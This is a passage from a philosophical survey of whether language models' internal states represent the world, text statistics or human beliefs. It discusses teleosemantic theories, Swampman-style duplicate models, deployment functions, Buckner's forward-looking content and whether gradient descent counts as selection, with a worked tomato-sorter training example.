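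Some philosophers think that people can have certain concepts, such as *pain* or *red*, only if they have had the relevant experience. Butlin replies that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, certainly understood English. Butlin recognises that Keller had other senses, but her example shows that a person can understand colour words without having seen colours.

On Butlin's account, social externalism does not explain how a base model could have states about things such as headaches. It explains how a system that already has concepts can have the same ones as others in its linguistic community. A system whose functions are all linguistic has no states about headaches, so there is no content for the public meaning of "headache" to adjust.

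Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the appeal to deference even for chatbots. They argue that a language model's outputs can have literal meanings only if the model has certain kinds of intentions, that it cannot plausibly have them, and that deference could not replace them. Butlin's version of deference requires only a disposition to accept correction, so the two sides disagree about whether a disposition is enough. Their dispute is also about outputs, so even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, an internal state could still have content of the simple kind that Shea ascribes to a rat's brain.

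A model's output could also refer to things in the world while its internal states were only about words. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, begin by defending the idea that language models are like photocopiers or printing presses, and show how even newly generated text could inherit its meaning from the human text behind it. A photocopy of a page about uranium is about uranium, although nothing inside the photocopier represents it. The word "uranium" in a model's output could likewise refer to uranium through the public language. Lederman and Mahowald then raise the problem that models can use new names for new entities, where there is no earlier human use of the name to inherit from. Still, a chain of usage that reaches back to uranium may give a word its reference without giving any internal state the function of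 tracking uranium.

### From word statistics to human beliefs

If a base model's states are about language, what about language do they represent? Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, answers this for one algorithm that produces word embeddings, which are vectors assigned to words. Using a consumer-based theory like Millikan's, Mallory concludes that an embedding describes the contexts in which a word appears. The embedding for "coconut" would then be accurate if the word occurs in the contexts that the embedding describes. The fact that coconuts grow on palm trees would matter only because it affects where people write the word.

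*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reaches a similar conclusion about language models as a whole. It argues that they have trouble meeting the historical condition in particular. It concludes that the activation vectors and features of a pre-trained model represent co-occurrence statistics (facts about which words occur together), and that fine-tuning then redirects representation towards human beliefs, as people express them in texts and in their annotations of a model's outputs.

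People who disagree about later training support the claim about pre-training. Grindrod argues in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) that the pre-training task concerns probabilistic relations between words, which makes it hard to find a function directed at anything else. Williams agrees. For a large model, "co-occurrence" must include more than counts of neighbouring words, since the probability of the next token can depend on thousands of earlier ones.

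In fine-tuning, a judge who believes that Sydney is Australia's capital will train the model to say so, which suggests that training follows the judge's beliefs. Williams instead describes fine-tuning as tending to select against inappropriate outputs because they are inappropriate. Both descriptions fit the cases in which the judge is right.

An experiment on fine-tuning helps clarify what it could mean to "redirect" a representation. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested models on negated statements about which country a city is in, such as "Paris is not in Italy". Two base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, answered "False" almost every time. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on sample responses, corrected their answers. Probes separated the true statements from the false ones about as well as the test could measure, both before and after fine-tuning, so the base models already carried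 the information but failed to use it. A probe trained on simple statements without "not" sorted the negated ones the wrong way round, because it had picked up a direction in the activations that encoded whether the city and the country belong together and ignored the negation. Two other base models, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, judged the negated statements perfectly without fine-tuning.

If a state's content depends on how the model uses it, this sort of change could give an old state new content, because the model now uses the state differently even though it correlates with the same things as before. The experiment can't distinguish content about cities from content about people's beliefs about cities, because people are mostly right about which country a city is in. Even the direction that ignored negation is ambiguous, since Paris is in France and the two names also tend to appear together in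 text.

The ICML paper also argues that a system can be competent about the world, and can even understand, without states directed at the world. This is an attractive idea because an adviser who knew everything that doctors believe about antibiotics, but had no views about antibiotics, could still tell a patient which drug to take and what to avoid while taking it. As long as doctors are right, this advice would be as good as a doctor's. Butlin would have to say that such a system does not understand the patient, because understanding requires concepts that refer to the same things as the patient's words.

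The two kinds of content differ when the doctors are wrong. If they all think that a useless drug works, the adviser will recommend it. If the adviser's state is about what the doctors believe, the state is correct and the advice fails because the doctors are mistaken. If the state is about the drug, the state is wrong. So a theory that assigns content about beliefs will count a model that repeats a universal error as having represented its subject correctly. That result is acceptable if the model's job is to report opinion, but odd if its job is to recommend drugs that work.

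### A connection borrowed from the raters

Cojocariu accepts that training is a genuine form of selection and asks what it selects for. A frog whose fly-detecting cells misfire at shadows goes hungry, so its success depends on the same world that the cells are supposed to track. In preference tuning, the model tracks text, and a human rater decides whether it has done well. Because only the rater interacts with the world, Cojocariu concludes that the model's selection history is connected to the world only through the raters.

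On this account, teleosemantics requires selection to take place in a medium where the system itself encounters the things it represents. Nobody needed to state this condition while the theory dealt only with animals. For animals, the medium is the world, and what counts as success comes from their own need to eat and stay alive. Human language also meets the condition, because the pressure on a child learning the word "hot" comes from being burned. For a language model, the medium is text, and success means producing suitable language. Raters do care about facts, but they compare an output with their own beliefs and pass on a score.

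Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. When a fly leaves the frog's field of view, the cells stop firing. Real fires are among the distant causes of a model's weights, but no fire is present when the model processes the word "fire", and nothing in the model changes if a fire goes out. In Cojocariu's illustration, settlers take an Earth-trained model to Mars. Their use of "heavy", "outside" and "storm" gradually shifts to suit low gravity, a lethal atmosphere and dust. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on what they write.

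The Mars case is weaker than it looks as an argument against content. The advice to step outside is wrong, but on a historical theory it is wrong in the same way as a frog's snap at a bee. A frog moved to a pond full of bees will keep snapping at them, since its own cells do not change to suit the new pond, although its descendants' cells might. The model and the frog both have states that suited an earlier environment, so the example shows that the model is out of date but does not show that its states were never about the outdoors.

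Present coupling is also too strong a requirement for thought in general. Historians can think about Richard I, though nobody alive is coupled to him as a frog is to a fly. The requirement may be reasonable for perception, the case for which Neander designed a causal theory.

These replies would not much trouble Cojocariu, because Cojocariu's argument about selection is part of a larger view. On that view, an organism is connected with its world through a history of encounters that matter to it, and is so connected before it has any content or language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two questions for a teleological theory: what makes a state a representation, and what gives it one content rather than another. Butlin and the ICML paper answer the second question by assigning models contents about text or beliefs. Cojocariu doubts that teleosemantics has answered the first,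 even for the frog. A teleosemanticist can set aside the larger view but still has to deal with the point about borrowing.

### How direct does selection have to be?

All three arguments depend on something like the premise that a state is about whatever selection was directly sensitive to. Without it, someone could reply, following Goldstein and Levinstein, that tracking the world was a means to making good predictions.

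The premise has a respectable basis. Let W be the facts about some subject, B the raters' beliefs about it, J the judgements that they record and θ the weights after tuning. The influence runs

W → B → J → θ.

If we hold fixed the starting weights, the prompts and the answers under comparison, then

P(θ | J, B, W) = P(θ | J).

Once we know the recorded judgements (J), learning the facts (W) tells us nothing more about how the weights will turn out. Statisticians say that J screens off W. In pre-training, the text screens off the world in the same way. If every coconut vanished tonight and the training text stayed the same, the trained weights would be the same too.

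But J also screens off B. Suppose a rater believes that the capital is Canberra but clicks on "Sydney" by accident. Training still raises the probability of "Sydney". Taken strictly, the premise therefore gives a tuned model states about clicks, not about human beliefs. To reach the ICML paper's conclusion, we have to trace the record back to the beliefs that explain it, and we then need a reason not to trace those beliefs back to the facts that explain them.

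Animals are also a problem for the strict premise. A frog's survival depended directly on the nutrients that reached its gut, and flies mattered because they contained nutrients. A child who learns "hot" from a burn learns because of signals from nerves in the skin. Those signals can occur without heat, since chilli peppers activate some of the same receptors. If directness settled content, the child's concept would be about the signals. Cojocariu can reply that the nerves belong to the child, whereas the raters are separate from the model. But requiring that any intermediary belong to the learner is different from requiring that there be no intermediary.

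Working dogs do no better on the requirement of directness, and they also fail the requirement of ownership. A handler trains a dog to find explosives by giving it a ball when it sits beside the right suitcase. The dog has no use for explosives, and the handler rewards it according to where the handler believes the sample is. The standard of success comes entirely from someone else, but we still readily say that the dog's state tracks explosives and that the dog makes a mistake when it sits beside a suitcase of cheese.

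Selection through an intermediary, such as a human trainer's judgement, can leave an animal tracking either the intermediary or the thing beyond it. Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. To find out what Hans was tracking, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him with questioners who did not know the answer. Hans failed, because his training had taught him to respond to small, involuntary movements that people made as the taps reached the right number.

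The dog can smell the explosives, whereas a text-only model cannot smell anything. Human testimony is a closer analogy. A pupil learns about uranium from a teacher's words, and the teacher marks the pupil's answers against the teacher's own beliefs, so both the information and the correction come through another person. If the teacher is wrong about uranium's melting point, the pupil will get full marks for repeating the error. We would still say that the pupil is wrong about uranium, not that the pupil is right about the teacher.

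Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude more generally that a mediated link still counts as a link. They point out that people also acquire concepts such as *democracy* and *university* through social learning, not through contact with documents or buildings. On their view, the objection that a model's content is borrowed concerns only where its states got that content, not whether they have any without an interpreter.

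Unlike a text-only model, the pupil could go to a laboratory and find out that the teacher was wrong. This difference would count against the model's states having content only if content required a system to encounter the world itself. Cojocariu believes it does, but the teleosemantic conditions do not include that requirement.

Someone who defends content about beliefs can give up strict directness and still argue that beliefs are the best place for the explanation to stop. Beliefs explain every reward that the raters deliberately gave, including those for false answers, whereas the facts explain only the rewards for true ones. Clicks explain every reward but not why the rewards form a pattern. This argument is better than the one from directness, but its strength depends on where the raters' beliefs come from. Suppose one rater has visited Canberra, another has checked an atlas and a third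 has written to the embassy. The best explanation of their agreement is that Canberra is the capital. If all three had copied the same mistaken web page, the explanation would stop at the page, and we would have no more reason to say that a state reinforced for matching their verdicts was about the capital than to say that Hans was doing sums.

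## The view that use or design matters more than training history

When we trace a reward back from a rater's click to the rater's belief, and perhaps to the fact behind that belief, we are looking for a state's function in the training that shaped it. Some philosophers also tie content to function, or at least to purpose, but look for its source outside the model's training. They consider what people use the model for, the language whose words it produces, how it would respond to its errors, or how well its parts now fit the world. The Center for Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence's *CFA* (2026), a call for abstracts for a workshop in Copenhagen, leaves open whether a component's function comes from training history, its causal role or the intentions of designers and users.

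### Duplicates with a different past

A duplicate has the same structure as the original but a different past, so it lets us see how much a theory depends on history. The best-known duplicate is Swampman, which the philosopher Donald Davidson described in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys Davidson and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact replica of him. The replica goes home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to carry on writing his papers. But no selection or learning shaped its brain, so a theory that ties content to history implies that at first its states are not about anything. Davidson denied that the replica could mean *house* by "house", since it had never learned the word. Many people find this hard to believe.

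Two of Coelho Mollo and Millière's cases are the counterparts for language models. One is the Swamp LLM, whose weights arose by pure chance. The other, which we can call the lucky pre-trained model, is a pre-trained model whose weights happen to match a tuned model's.

Historical theorists often accept that Swampman starts without content and deny that this counts against them. According to Abram Demski's post *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, David Papineau compares teleosemantics with the claim that water is H₂O. We can imagine another liquid that behaves exactly like water, but imagining it is no evidence against the claim. This is a fair answer to an objection that relies on a miracle. Copying a neural network's weights does not create a swamp case either, because the copy inherits the original's history as a young frog inherits its ancestors'. But a network's history and present role can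 differ without a miracle, because companies often use models for jobs that training never rewarded.

Shea also accepts that a swamp creature would start without content, but thinks it could acquire functions quickly, because learning and survival can produce them within a single lifetime. If Swampman keeps steering round deep water and so does not drown, that success soon helps explain why he is still alive to do it. Demski similarly suggests that Swampman's brain would soon start improving his thoughts as he looked around and considered his situation. On these views, the hard-to-believe verdict that Swampman's states lack content applies only for a short period.

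A Swamp LLM is in a worse position because it is not an organism, so mere survival gives it no functions, and if its weights are fixed, answering questions does not change it. It would need some training to acquire functions, though perhaps very little. In DPO, the size of an update depends on how far the model has moved since tuning began, which is zero at the first update. With the simplified scores of the Canberra example, the first update would therefore raise the score of "Canberra" by the same amount in a Swamp LLM that already gave it a probability of 95 per cent as in a model that gave it 30 per cent. Ten comparisons about capitals could then strengthen a state because it had made true answers more likely, and on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account the state would begin to acquire a function.

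### Functions that come from deployment

In 2025 Williams still used training history to decide what a language model's task is. A year later he proposed an alternative in his talk *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, listed in the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's *ESPP 2026 Programme* (2026). Etiological functions, such as selected-effects functions, derive from a thing's causal history, and metasemantics is the study of what gives things their meaning. Williams points out that theories of representation took etiological functions from biology, whereas AI systems are artefacts that people make and use for their own purposes.

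A system has the deployment function of doing X if people design it, deploy it or use it to do X. If a museum uses a chatbot to answer visitors' questions about geography, the chatbot has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it only to predict the next token. A component of the system has the function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F. If the chatbot's answers about capitals are usually right because one internal state carries information about capitals, then carrying that information is the state's function.

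This second step is Williams's answer to Hurshman's 2024 argument that the parts of an opaque network cannot get functions from anyone's intentions. An engineer who puts a valve in a pump knows what the valve is for, but nobody designs the individual parts of a trained network, and engineers usually have no beliefs about what those parts do.

Williams replies with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea, and the minerals help it do so. Williams concludes that the minerals' function is to form these structures. People's intentions about the whole can therefore give functions to parts they know nothing about.

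Hurshman could accept the chemistry and still deny that the minerals have a function. Suppose a speck of grit gets into a watch that runs fast and slows it just enough to keep good time. The watch's job is to tell the time, and the grit helps by slowing the mechanism, so on Williams's definition that is the grit's function. Most of us would call it a lucky accident. A historical theorist can explain how the grit differs from a state in a trained network, because training may have kept the state for the help it gives, while the grit is not there for that reason. Williams could reply that someone who relies on the watch now needs the grit to slow it, however the grit got there.

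Williams sets three requirements for functions that could give AI systems content. They must provide a standard that a component can fail to meet, allow for misrepresentation, and be relevant to the explanations researchers seek. Robert Cummins's rival account, which defines a part's function as its current contribution to a larger system, provides no such standard. A deployment function provides one because the system is supposed to do a job. If the chatbot's state is supposed to carry information about capitals and fails to, it misrepresents.

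This definition, however, has difficulty accounting for malfunction. A component has the function of doing F if it contributes by doing F, so a component that is failing to do F seems not to have the function. Williams refers to a component's "characteristic contribution", which suggests that we should look at many occasions together. A state that carries the right information about 190 capitals has a characteristic contribution, so it misrepresents if it gets another ten wrong. But a component that has never worked has no characteristic contribution, so it can't fall short of one. On a historical theory, a heart that has been defective from birth can still have the function of pumping blood.

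Etiological functions also meet the first two requirements, so Williams bases his case against them on the third. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of networks, attribute contents to internal states to predict failures, correct bad behaviour and build more useful models. They usually want to know how a state contributes to the task people now use the model for. The role that training stabilised may be different, and Williams thinks it is less relevant to their work.

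The tomato sorters suggest that researchers may need to know both a unit's deployment function and its training history. Suppose a grower buys the sorter whose trainer used a colour chart and deploys it to pick ripe tomatoes. The unit means *ripe* according to its deployment function, but *red* according to its history. If it means *ripe*, its errors are the decisions the grower needs to correct. In most of those cases, though, the unit was right about the colour, and colour was a poor guide to ripeness. Knowing that the sorter was trained on colour would help the grower understand why it gets those particular tomatoes wrong.

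For the duplicate models, only present use matters. The Swamp LLM has no deployment functions until people start using it to answer questions. The lucky pre-trained model has the same functions as the tuned one if people use both in the same way. Nobody deploys Swampman, so he has no deployment functions. But Williams offers the account only for AI systems, which leaves room for a different account of living things.

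A historical theorist can object that this makes a model's content depend on people's minds, and so cannot explain where meaning originally comes from. Shea grants that design cannot explain this. A comment on *Teleosemantics & Swampman* distinguishes original content, which no other content brought about, from intrinsic content, which does not depend on anyone's interpretation. Content from deployment is not original. It might be intrinsic, since nobody has to interpret the state about capitals, just as no Roman had to interpret the minerals. But if everyone stopped wanting factual answers from the chatbot, the state would lose its function, and so its content, even though nothing inside the chatbot had changed.

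Different users can also want different things from the same model. A novelist might use the museum's chatbot to write lines for a character who is bad at geography. For the museum, a state succeeds by tracking the real capitals, but for the novelist it might succeed by tracking common mistakes. Butlin avoids this result by excluding mere use, such as propping a door open with a brick. Williams includes use, so he has to say that the state either has two contents or has content only relative to a task. An interpretability researcher might accept task-relative content, since Harding's tests also start from a stipulated task. It is less satisfactory for anyone who wants to know what the state means regardless of who is using the model.

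### Functions that belong to words

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod considers whether a language model's output is a meaningful use of language. Grindrod starts from the functions of words, regardless of what the model's internal states represent. Grindrod agrees with Butlin that pre-training does not give a model functions that concern the world, and imagines a model trained on an elaborate artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing. The model could become very good at predicting and producing this language. English is different because its words already had meanings before any model learned to produce them.

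Grindrod's main argument uses Millikan's theory of language, on which words and grammatical forms have histories of reproduction, much as biological traits do. If someone truly says "The bridge is closed", the listener avoids a wasted journey and the speaker gets the listener to take another road. Because both benefit, people go on using such sentences and responding to them in the same way. Millikan calls the effect that keeps a practice going its stabilising function. The stabilising function of declarative sentences is to produce true beliefs in hearers. A particular sentence has this function even if it fails to produce a true belief, because the function depends on the history of sentences of that kind.

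For Millikan, a device has meaning only if it has a function and performs it by means of a mapping between the device and the world. A honeybee's dance gets other bees to the nectar because features of the dance correspond to where the nectar is. A declarative sentence likewise corresponds to a possible state of affairs, and this correspondence gives the sentence its truth conditions.

For Grindrod, a particular use of a word belongs to the word's history if the word's function helps explain why it was reproduced on that occasion. When an ant traces a word in the sand by chance, the word's function doesn't help explain the marks, so they mean nothing. Grindrod also excludes a bi-gram model, which chooses each word based only on the one before. A large language model qualifies because its training involves a much deeper analysis of usage. The factors that lead people to use a word, including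 its function, can appear in the model as latent variables that affect when it produces the word.

The contrast with the bi-gram model is less sharp than the contrast with the ant. People write "heavy rain" because it is useful, and a bi-gram model produces "rain" after "heavy" because people have written it so often. The function of the words therefore helps explain the bi-gram model's output as well as the larger model's. Grindrod can say that the larger model has captured more of why people use the words, but this looks like a difference of degree. Grindrod also acknowledges that a word's function explains a model's output differently from a person's, because it influences the model through a massive analysis of past usage.

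Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion from Gareth Evans's account of names. On that account, each name has a shared body of information about its bearer. Some speakers, the producers, can add to this information because they can interact with the bearer. Others, the consumers, rely on what producers have contributed, as everyone now alive does when using the name "Aristotle", but they still refer to the bearer. Grindrod argues that language models are only ever consumers of names. Even models without special training can tell fairly well whether a name in a sentence belongs to a person, a place or an organisation, which suggests that they have stored some of the relevant information.

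Evans thought that a speaker must also intend to take part in the practice of using a name. Grindrod drops this condition so that models without intentions can qualify, but then needs another way to settle which of two people called Barbara a sentence is about. One option is that later conversation settles it. Grindrod leaves open how to settle the reference of words such as "that". This is harder because theories that do without the speaker's intentions often appeal to gestures or to what stands out in the surroundings, and language models have little access to either.

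Grindrod's account still depends on history, but mostly on the history of the language. The lucky pre-trained model uses words meaningfully despite the coincidence in its weights, because ordinary pre-training is enough. The Swamp LLM's sentences seem to be meaningless, like the ant's, since no one's use of English explains why its weights produce them. Swampman's first "Good morning" would also be meaningless, though he could soon join the practice by picking up words from other people and repeating them because they work.

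Someone who thinks preference tuning gives a model states about the world can accept all of this. On Grindrod's account, the word "Canberra" could refer to the city whether the internal state that produced it was about the city, people's beliefs or only text. We would still need a theory of the internal state to find out what it was about.

### Content that depends on future revision

In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) explains content in terms of the learner's future. He begins with a dilemma for Dretske. Requiring perfect correlation during learning is too strict, since learners make mistakes all the time, but if a weaker correlation is enough, too many contents qualify. A state that makes a bird peck will correlate to some degree with houseflies, flies, prey and small, dark, moving specks, and reinforcement responds to all of these correlations.

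Buckner uses the animal's response to its own errors to choose between a representation's possible contents. On this view, the content is the property that the representation would probably come to indicate better in the animal's environment if correcting errors changed it. Unlike Shea, Buckner applies this to representations attributed to a whole animal. Simpler states can have simpler contents that come from evolution or conditioning, and more sophisticated representations build on these.

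Buckner illustrates how this could work with Gluck and Myers's model of the hippocampus, a network that predicts its next sensory input from its current one and changes its weights to reduce the prediction error. Its middle layer is smaller than its input layer, so the network cannot store every pattern separately. It learns to merge patterns that lead to the same outcome and to separate those that lead to different ones. Over time its representations settle on groups of features that reliably occur together, and in nature these groups often belong to real kinds of thing, such as ducks.

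An animal might take a plastic decoy for a duck. From earlier experience, it expects quacking and feathers, and when neither appears, it gives more weight to quacking next time. Further corrections like this will bring its representation closer to ducks, so the representation already means *duck* even though decoys can still set it off. The animal does not need to be told that the decoy is not a duck, or to know where its corrections are leading. The error signal comes from comparing a present prediction with a present input, which answers the objection that a future content would have to cause a present error.

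Buckner's young daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a "big kitty". She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so nothing in her past had distinguished the two. But children reliably learn the difference, so Buckner says that her concept already meant *cat* and that she misapplied it. Frogs that never stop snapping at pellets, whatever happens, have no content of this more sophisticated kind.

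To show that the theory is useful, Buckner cites an experiment on ravens by Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016). Ravens hide food more cautiously when a rival is watching, but they might be responding only to the direction of the rival's gaze. The researchers first let ravens use a peephole to watch an experimenter hide food, so that they could steal it. Later the ravens hid food beside an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They behaved as they did when a rival was in full view, although there was no gaze to follow. This is good evidence that ravens can connect a new cue with being seen, though some sceptics are unconvinced. It does not favour the view that content depends on the future rather than the past, because a historical theorist could say that evolution or learning shaped the ravens' state to track being seen.

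Buckner developed the theory for animals that keep learning all their lives, and it has awkward results for language models. He excludes learning from an outside source that supplies the right answers, because the source would then determine what counts as right, which a theory of content is supposed to explain. That seems to exclude preference tuning, which relies on raters. Pre-training is more promising, since the model makes predictions and the text shows whether they were right, but the corrections push the model towards whatever makes text easier to predict. And once developers freeze a model's weights, it can no longer correct its representations, just as the frog can't. Contents that it had during training would disappear when training stopped.

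On this theory, Swampman's states have the same contents as Davidson's from the start, because his brain would correct its errors in the same way. The Swamp LLM and the lucky pre-trained model also have the same contents as the models they duplicate, provided that each faces the same future as its duplicate. If all their weights are fixed, none of them has contents of the more sophisticated kind. But two identical models could differ in content if one were about to learn from text and the other from the results of a robot's movements.

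Buckner's definition may still depend on history, because it requires that the learning be functioning properly. If "properly" means "as evolution selected it to function", then Swampman's learning cannot function properly, and his states again have no content. Buckner could instead say that learning functions properly when it tends to reduce prediction error. Swampman's states would then keep their content, but Buckner would need to defend that standard without relying on selection.

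Shea rejects future-based functions because future benefits cannot explain present behaviour, whereas Buckner thinks attributing a content should help us predict how an animal will behave, including how it will change after a mistake. A tendency to correct errors in a certain direction is a present fact about the animal and its surroundings. The two views differ over an animal that could never learn to tell flies from pellets, however much evidence it had. Shea can still say that its state is about flies if catching flies explains why the state is there, but Buckner refuses to attribute a content that the animal could not learn to track.

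### What a symbol has been optimised to reflect

In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski, who works on AI alignment, reduces teleosemantics to the idea that something means what it "has been optimized to reflect". This explains why a map represents a town and not the reverse. Correlation cannot explain it, because each carries as much information about the other, but the mapmaker adjusted the map to fit the town and left the town as it was. Demski sees no need to build evolution into the theory, even though evolution optimised people, people optimised gradient descent, and gradient descent optimised language models.

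Someone who lies that the sun is green today has not chosen those words to fit the sun, which seems to be a counterexample. Demski responds by considering the whole community, which discourages lying and corrects people who misuse words. If someone says "wire" to mean a hose, the word still means a wire, because the community keeps it connected with wires. Grindrod similarly holds that words have functions that do not depend on what a particular speaker is doing.

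Demski first said that Swampman's thoughts have meaning because we can predict them well by assuming that they fit the world, much as we predict a chess grandmaster's moves by assuming a desire to win. James Diacoumis objected that nothing had actually optimised Swampman's thoughts, and that a theory that settles for treating them as if something had is no longer teleosemantics, even if doing so might be useful. Demski replied by distinguishing two senses of "optimised". A thing is historically optimised if a past process optimised it, and structurally optimised if its present structure is what we would expect from such a process.

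Each sense has a drawback. If meaning requires historical optimisation, Swampman's thoughts have none when he first appears. If structural optimisation is enough, some accidents have meaning too. Somewhere in the universe, the atoms of a gas will at some moment happen to spell "1+1=2". Demski thinks we have to be able to consider that patch of gas at that moment alone, and there the assumption that someone wrote a true equation predicts the arrangement very well. The gas then looks optimised, even though we predict gases in general much better by assuming that their atoms move at random. Demski regards the choice between the two senses as largely open, and would mostly accept the historical verdict on Swampman because the case depends on a miracle that does not matter for AI safety.

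Commenters on the post suggest ways to reduce these problems. One proposes counting a structure as meaningful only if one mechanism produces a state and another uses it. This test includes Swampman and excludes the gas, but the commenter concedes that, without history, there may be several candidates for the mechanism that uses the state. *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* suggests looking for mechanisms that compensate for disturbances and so keep a state connected with the same thing. That thing would then determine when the system was broken or deceived, even if no designer had ever considered the matter.

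Another commenter observes that almost any human assembled at random would talk nonsense, so whoever picks out a coherent Swampman has already done some selecting. The point applies more realistically to the Swamp LLM, since almost any random set of weights would produce gibberish. If someone generated sets of weights until one answered questions correctly, and kept it for its answers, it would have a history of selection even though its weights came about by chance. A true Swamp LLM would have to arise without anyone searching for it.

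If structural optimisation is enough for meaning, the states of Swampman, the Swamp LLM and the lucky pre-trained model mean the same as those of the originals. If meaning requires history, the Swamp LLM's states mean nothing, and the lucky pre-trained model's states mean only what they were optimised to reflect as the model learned to predict text.

The structural reading also has to treat the two tomato sorters alike. An engineer who examined either machine would find that its unit matches redness more closely than ripeness, which suggests that its purpose is to detect red tomatoes. But the machine also gives weight to softness, which would be pointless if colour were all that mattered. The engineer might reasonably decide either way, but would have to reach the same conclusion about both machines, even though only one trainer tasted the tomatoes.

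## Whether gradient descent selects internal states for what they do

Theories that derive content from a model's training assume that training selects some internal states over others because of what they do. But gradient descent may only adjust a network the way someone turns a tap until the water is warm, which we would not usually call selection. If so, the states it produces have no selected-effects functions.

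### What selection requires

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out the standard conditions for natural selection. Individuals in a population must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. A network in training does not meet these conditions, because there is only one of it and it has no offspring.

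For Garson, a trait can have a function through differential retention, in which some items last while others of their kind drop out. Synapses compete for limited resources in the brain, and the survival of one can cause the loss of its neighbour. Garson still requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. Hard pebbles outlast soft ones on a beach, but being hard is not their function, because the survival of one pebble makes no difference to the rest. By this standard, parts of a network would have to compete with one another to have functions.

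In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) also drops the requirement for a population. On this account, a single system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary randomly, some of its states persist longer than others, and each new state persists about as long as the states just before it. Arthur's example, adapted from Richard Dawkins and Neander, is a single combination lock that is never copied. It has 23 wheels of letters and one correct phrase. Spinning every wheel once a second would take about 10²⁵ years to produce the phrase. If each wheel stops once it shows the right letter, the expected time is about a minute and a half. If the letters must also be fixed in order from left to right, it is about ten minutes.

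In 1984, the philosopher Elliott Sober included a population in his definition of selection. Arthur replies that people can select a dish from a single menu, but that example only concerns the ordinary meaning of "select". The lock is a better argument because it shows that improvements can accumulate without a population. But it depends on something checking each letter separately. Natural selection cannot do this, since an organism survives or dies as a whole.

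Sober also distinguished selection of a thing from selection for a property. In a child's toy, balls of several sizes rest on a stack of discs with holes that get smaller towards the bottom. When someone shakes the toy, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and all of those happen to be green. This is selection of green balls but for small size, because a large green ball would have stuck. Similarly, selection favoured hearts that thump, but it favoured them for pumping. Teleosemantics needs selection for a property, so a state must have come through training because of something it did.

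### One step of gradient descent

Gradient descent changes each weight w by the rule

w → w − η ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss, η is the learning rate and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss would rise if w increased slightly.

Suppose a new tomato sorter has two hidden units. Unit A is +1 for soft tomatoes and −1 for hard ones. Unit B is +1 for tomatoes on the left of the belt and −1 for those on the right. The output is ŷ = w_A A + w_B B, and the target y is +1 for a ripe tomato and −1 for an unripe one. The loss is half the squared error, averaged over the batch, so each step changes w_A by the learning rate η times the average of (y − ŷ)A, and likewise for B. Both weights start at 0.2, and η is 0.5. In this batch of four, the soft tomatoes are the ripe ones.

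| Tomato | ŷ | Error, y − ŷ | Change to w_A | Change to w_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe, left | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.075 | +0.075 |
| Ripe, right | 0 | 1.0 | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| Unripe, left | 0 | −1.0 | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| Unripe, right | −0.4 | −0.6 | +0.075 | +0.075 |
| Total | | | +0.4 | −0.1 |

The weight on A rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the weight on B falls to 0.1, and the loss falls from 0.34 to 0.085. Every tomato raised A's weight because A's activity matched the tomato's ripeness each time. B's activity was unrelated to ripeness, so it lowered the loss on two tomatoes and raised it by more on the other two.

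A unit that stayed at 0 for every tomato would get no updates from gradient descent, so its weight would stay the same throughout training. But developers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A weight then keeps its size only as long as it helps lower the loss enough to offset the decay. This is close to what Garson means by differential retention, though it does not yet show that the units compete.

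The weights into a unit also change, each in proportion to the unit's outgoing weight. A unit that already influences the output therefore adapts faster than one with little influence.

### One lineage and directed changes

Mutations arise whether or not they would be useful, and natural selection then filters the results. In the tomato update, the algorithm instead calculated the direction of improvement from the one existing sorter and moved every weight that way, without anyone building a sorter with a larger w_B and rejecting it because it did worse.

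Arthur still counts training as cumulative selection. In this account, the features are the weights, the small learning rate keeps each state similar to the last, and weights close to their best values persist because their gradients are small. Arthur concedes that the gradient makes the variation not fully random, but writes that allowing such biased search "seems to do little harm", and compares it with selective breeding. The comparison is imperfect because the gradient directs the variation itself, while a breeder chooses which dogs mate but not their mutations.

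Persistence is also a problematic test. A unit that outputs 0 for every input has no gradient, so without weight decay it persists at least as well as the most useful unit in the network. Because it does nothing, it would be odd to say it has a function.

Directed variation matters less if we ask why a unit became stronger. The change to w_A was η times the average of (y − ŷ)A, so it depended on how A responded to actual tomatoes. A therefore gained influence because of what it did, as a selected-effects function requires. The origin of a state is harder to explain this way, because the gradient can push a unit towards detecting softness before it has ever done so. But training takes many small steps, and after the first few, each version of the unit is a slight modification of one that already detected softness to some degree and gained influence by doing so.

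One place to look for the missing population is inside the network. Schaub (2019), in *What are Neural Networks made of?*, proposes that training is a form of genetic programming, a method that breeds computer programs by keeping the fittest and recombining their parts. In a network, the candidates would be features. Random starting weights supply many weak features, each gradient step strengthens those that correlate with the target, and later layers combine the successful ones. Schaub estimates that the language model BERT has over eight million candidates at every layer, but this estimate counts each neuron separately at each of 512 positions in the text. The same weights serve all of those positions, so far fewer features can survive or disappear independently. Schaub ran no experiment to test the proposal.

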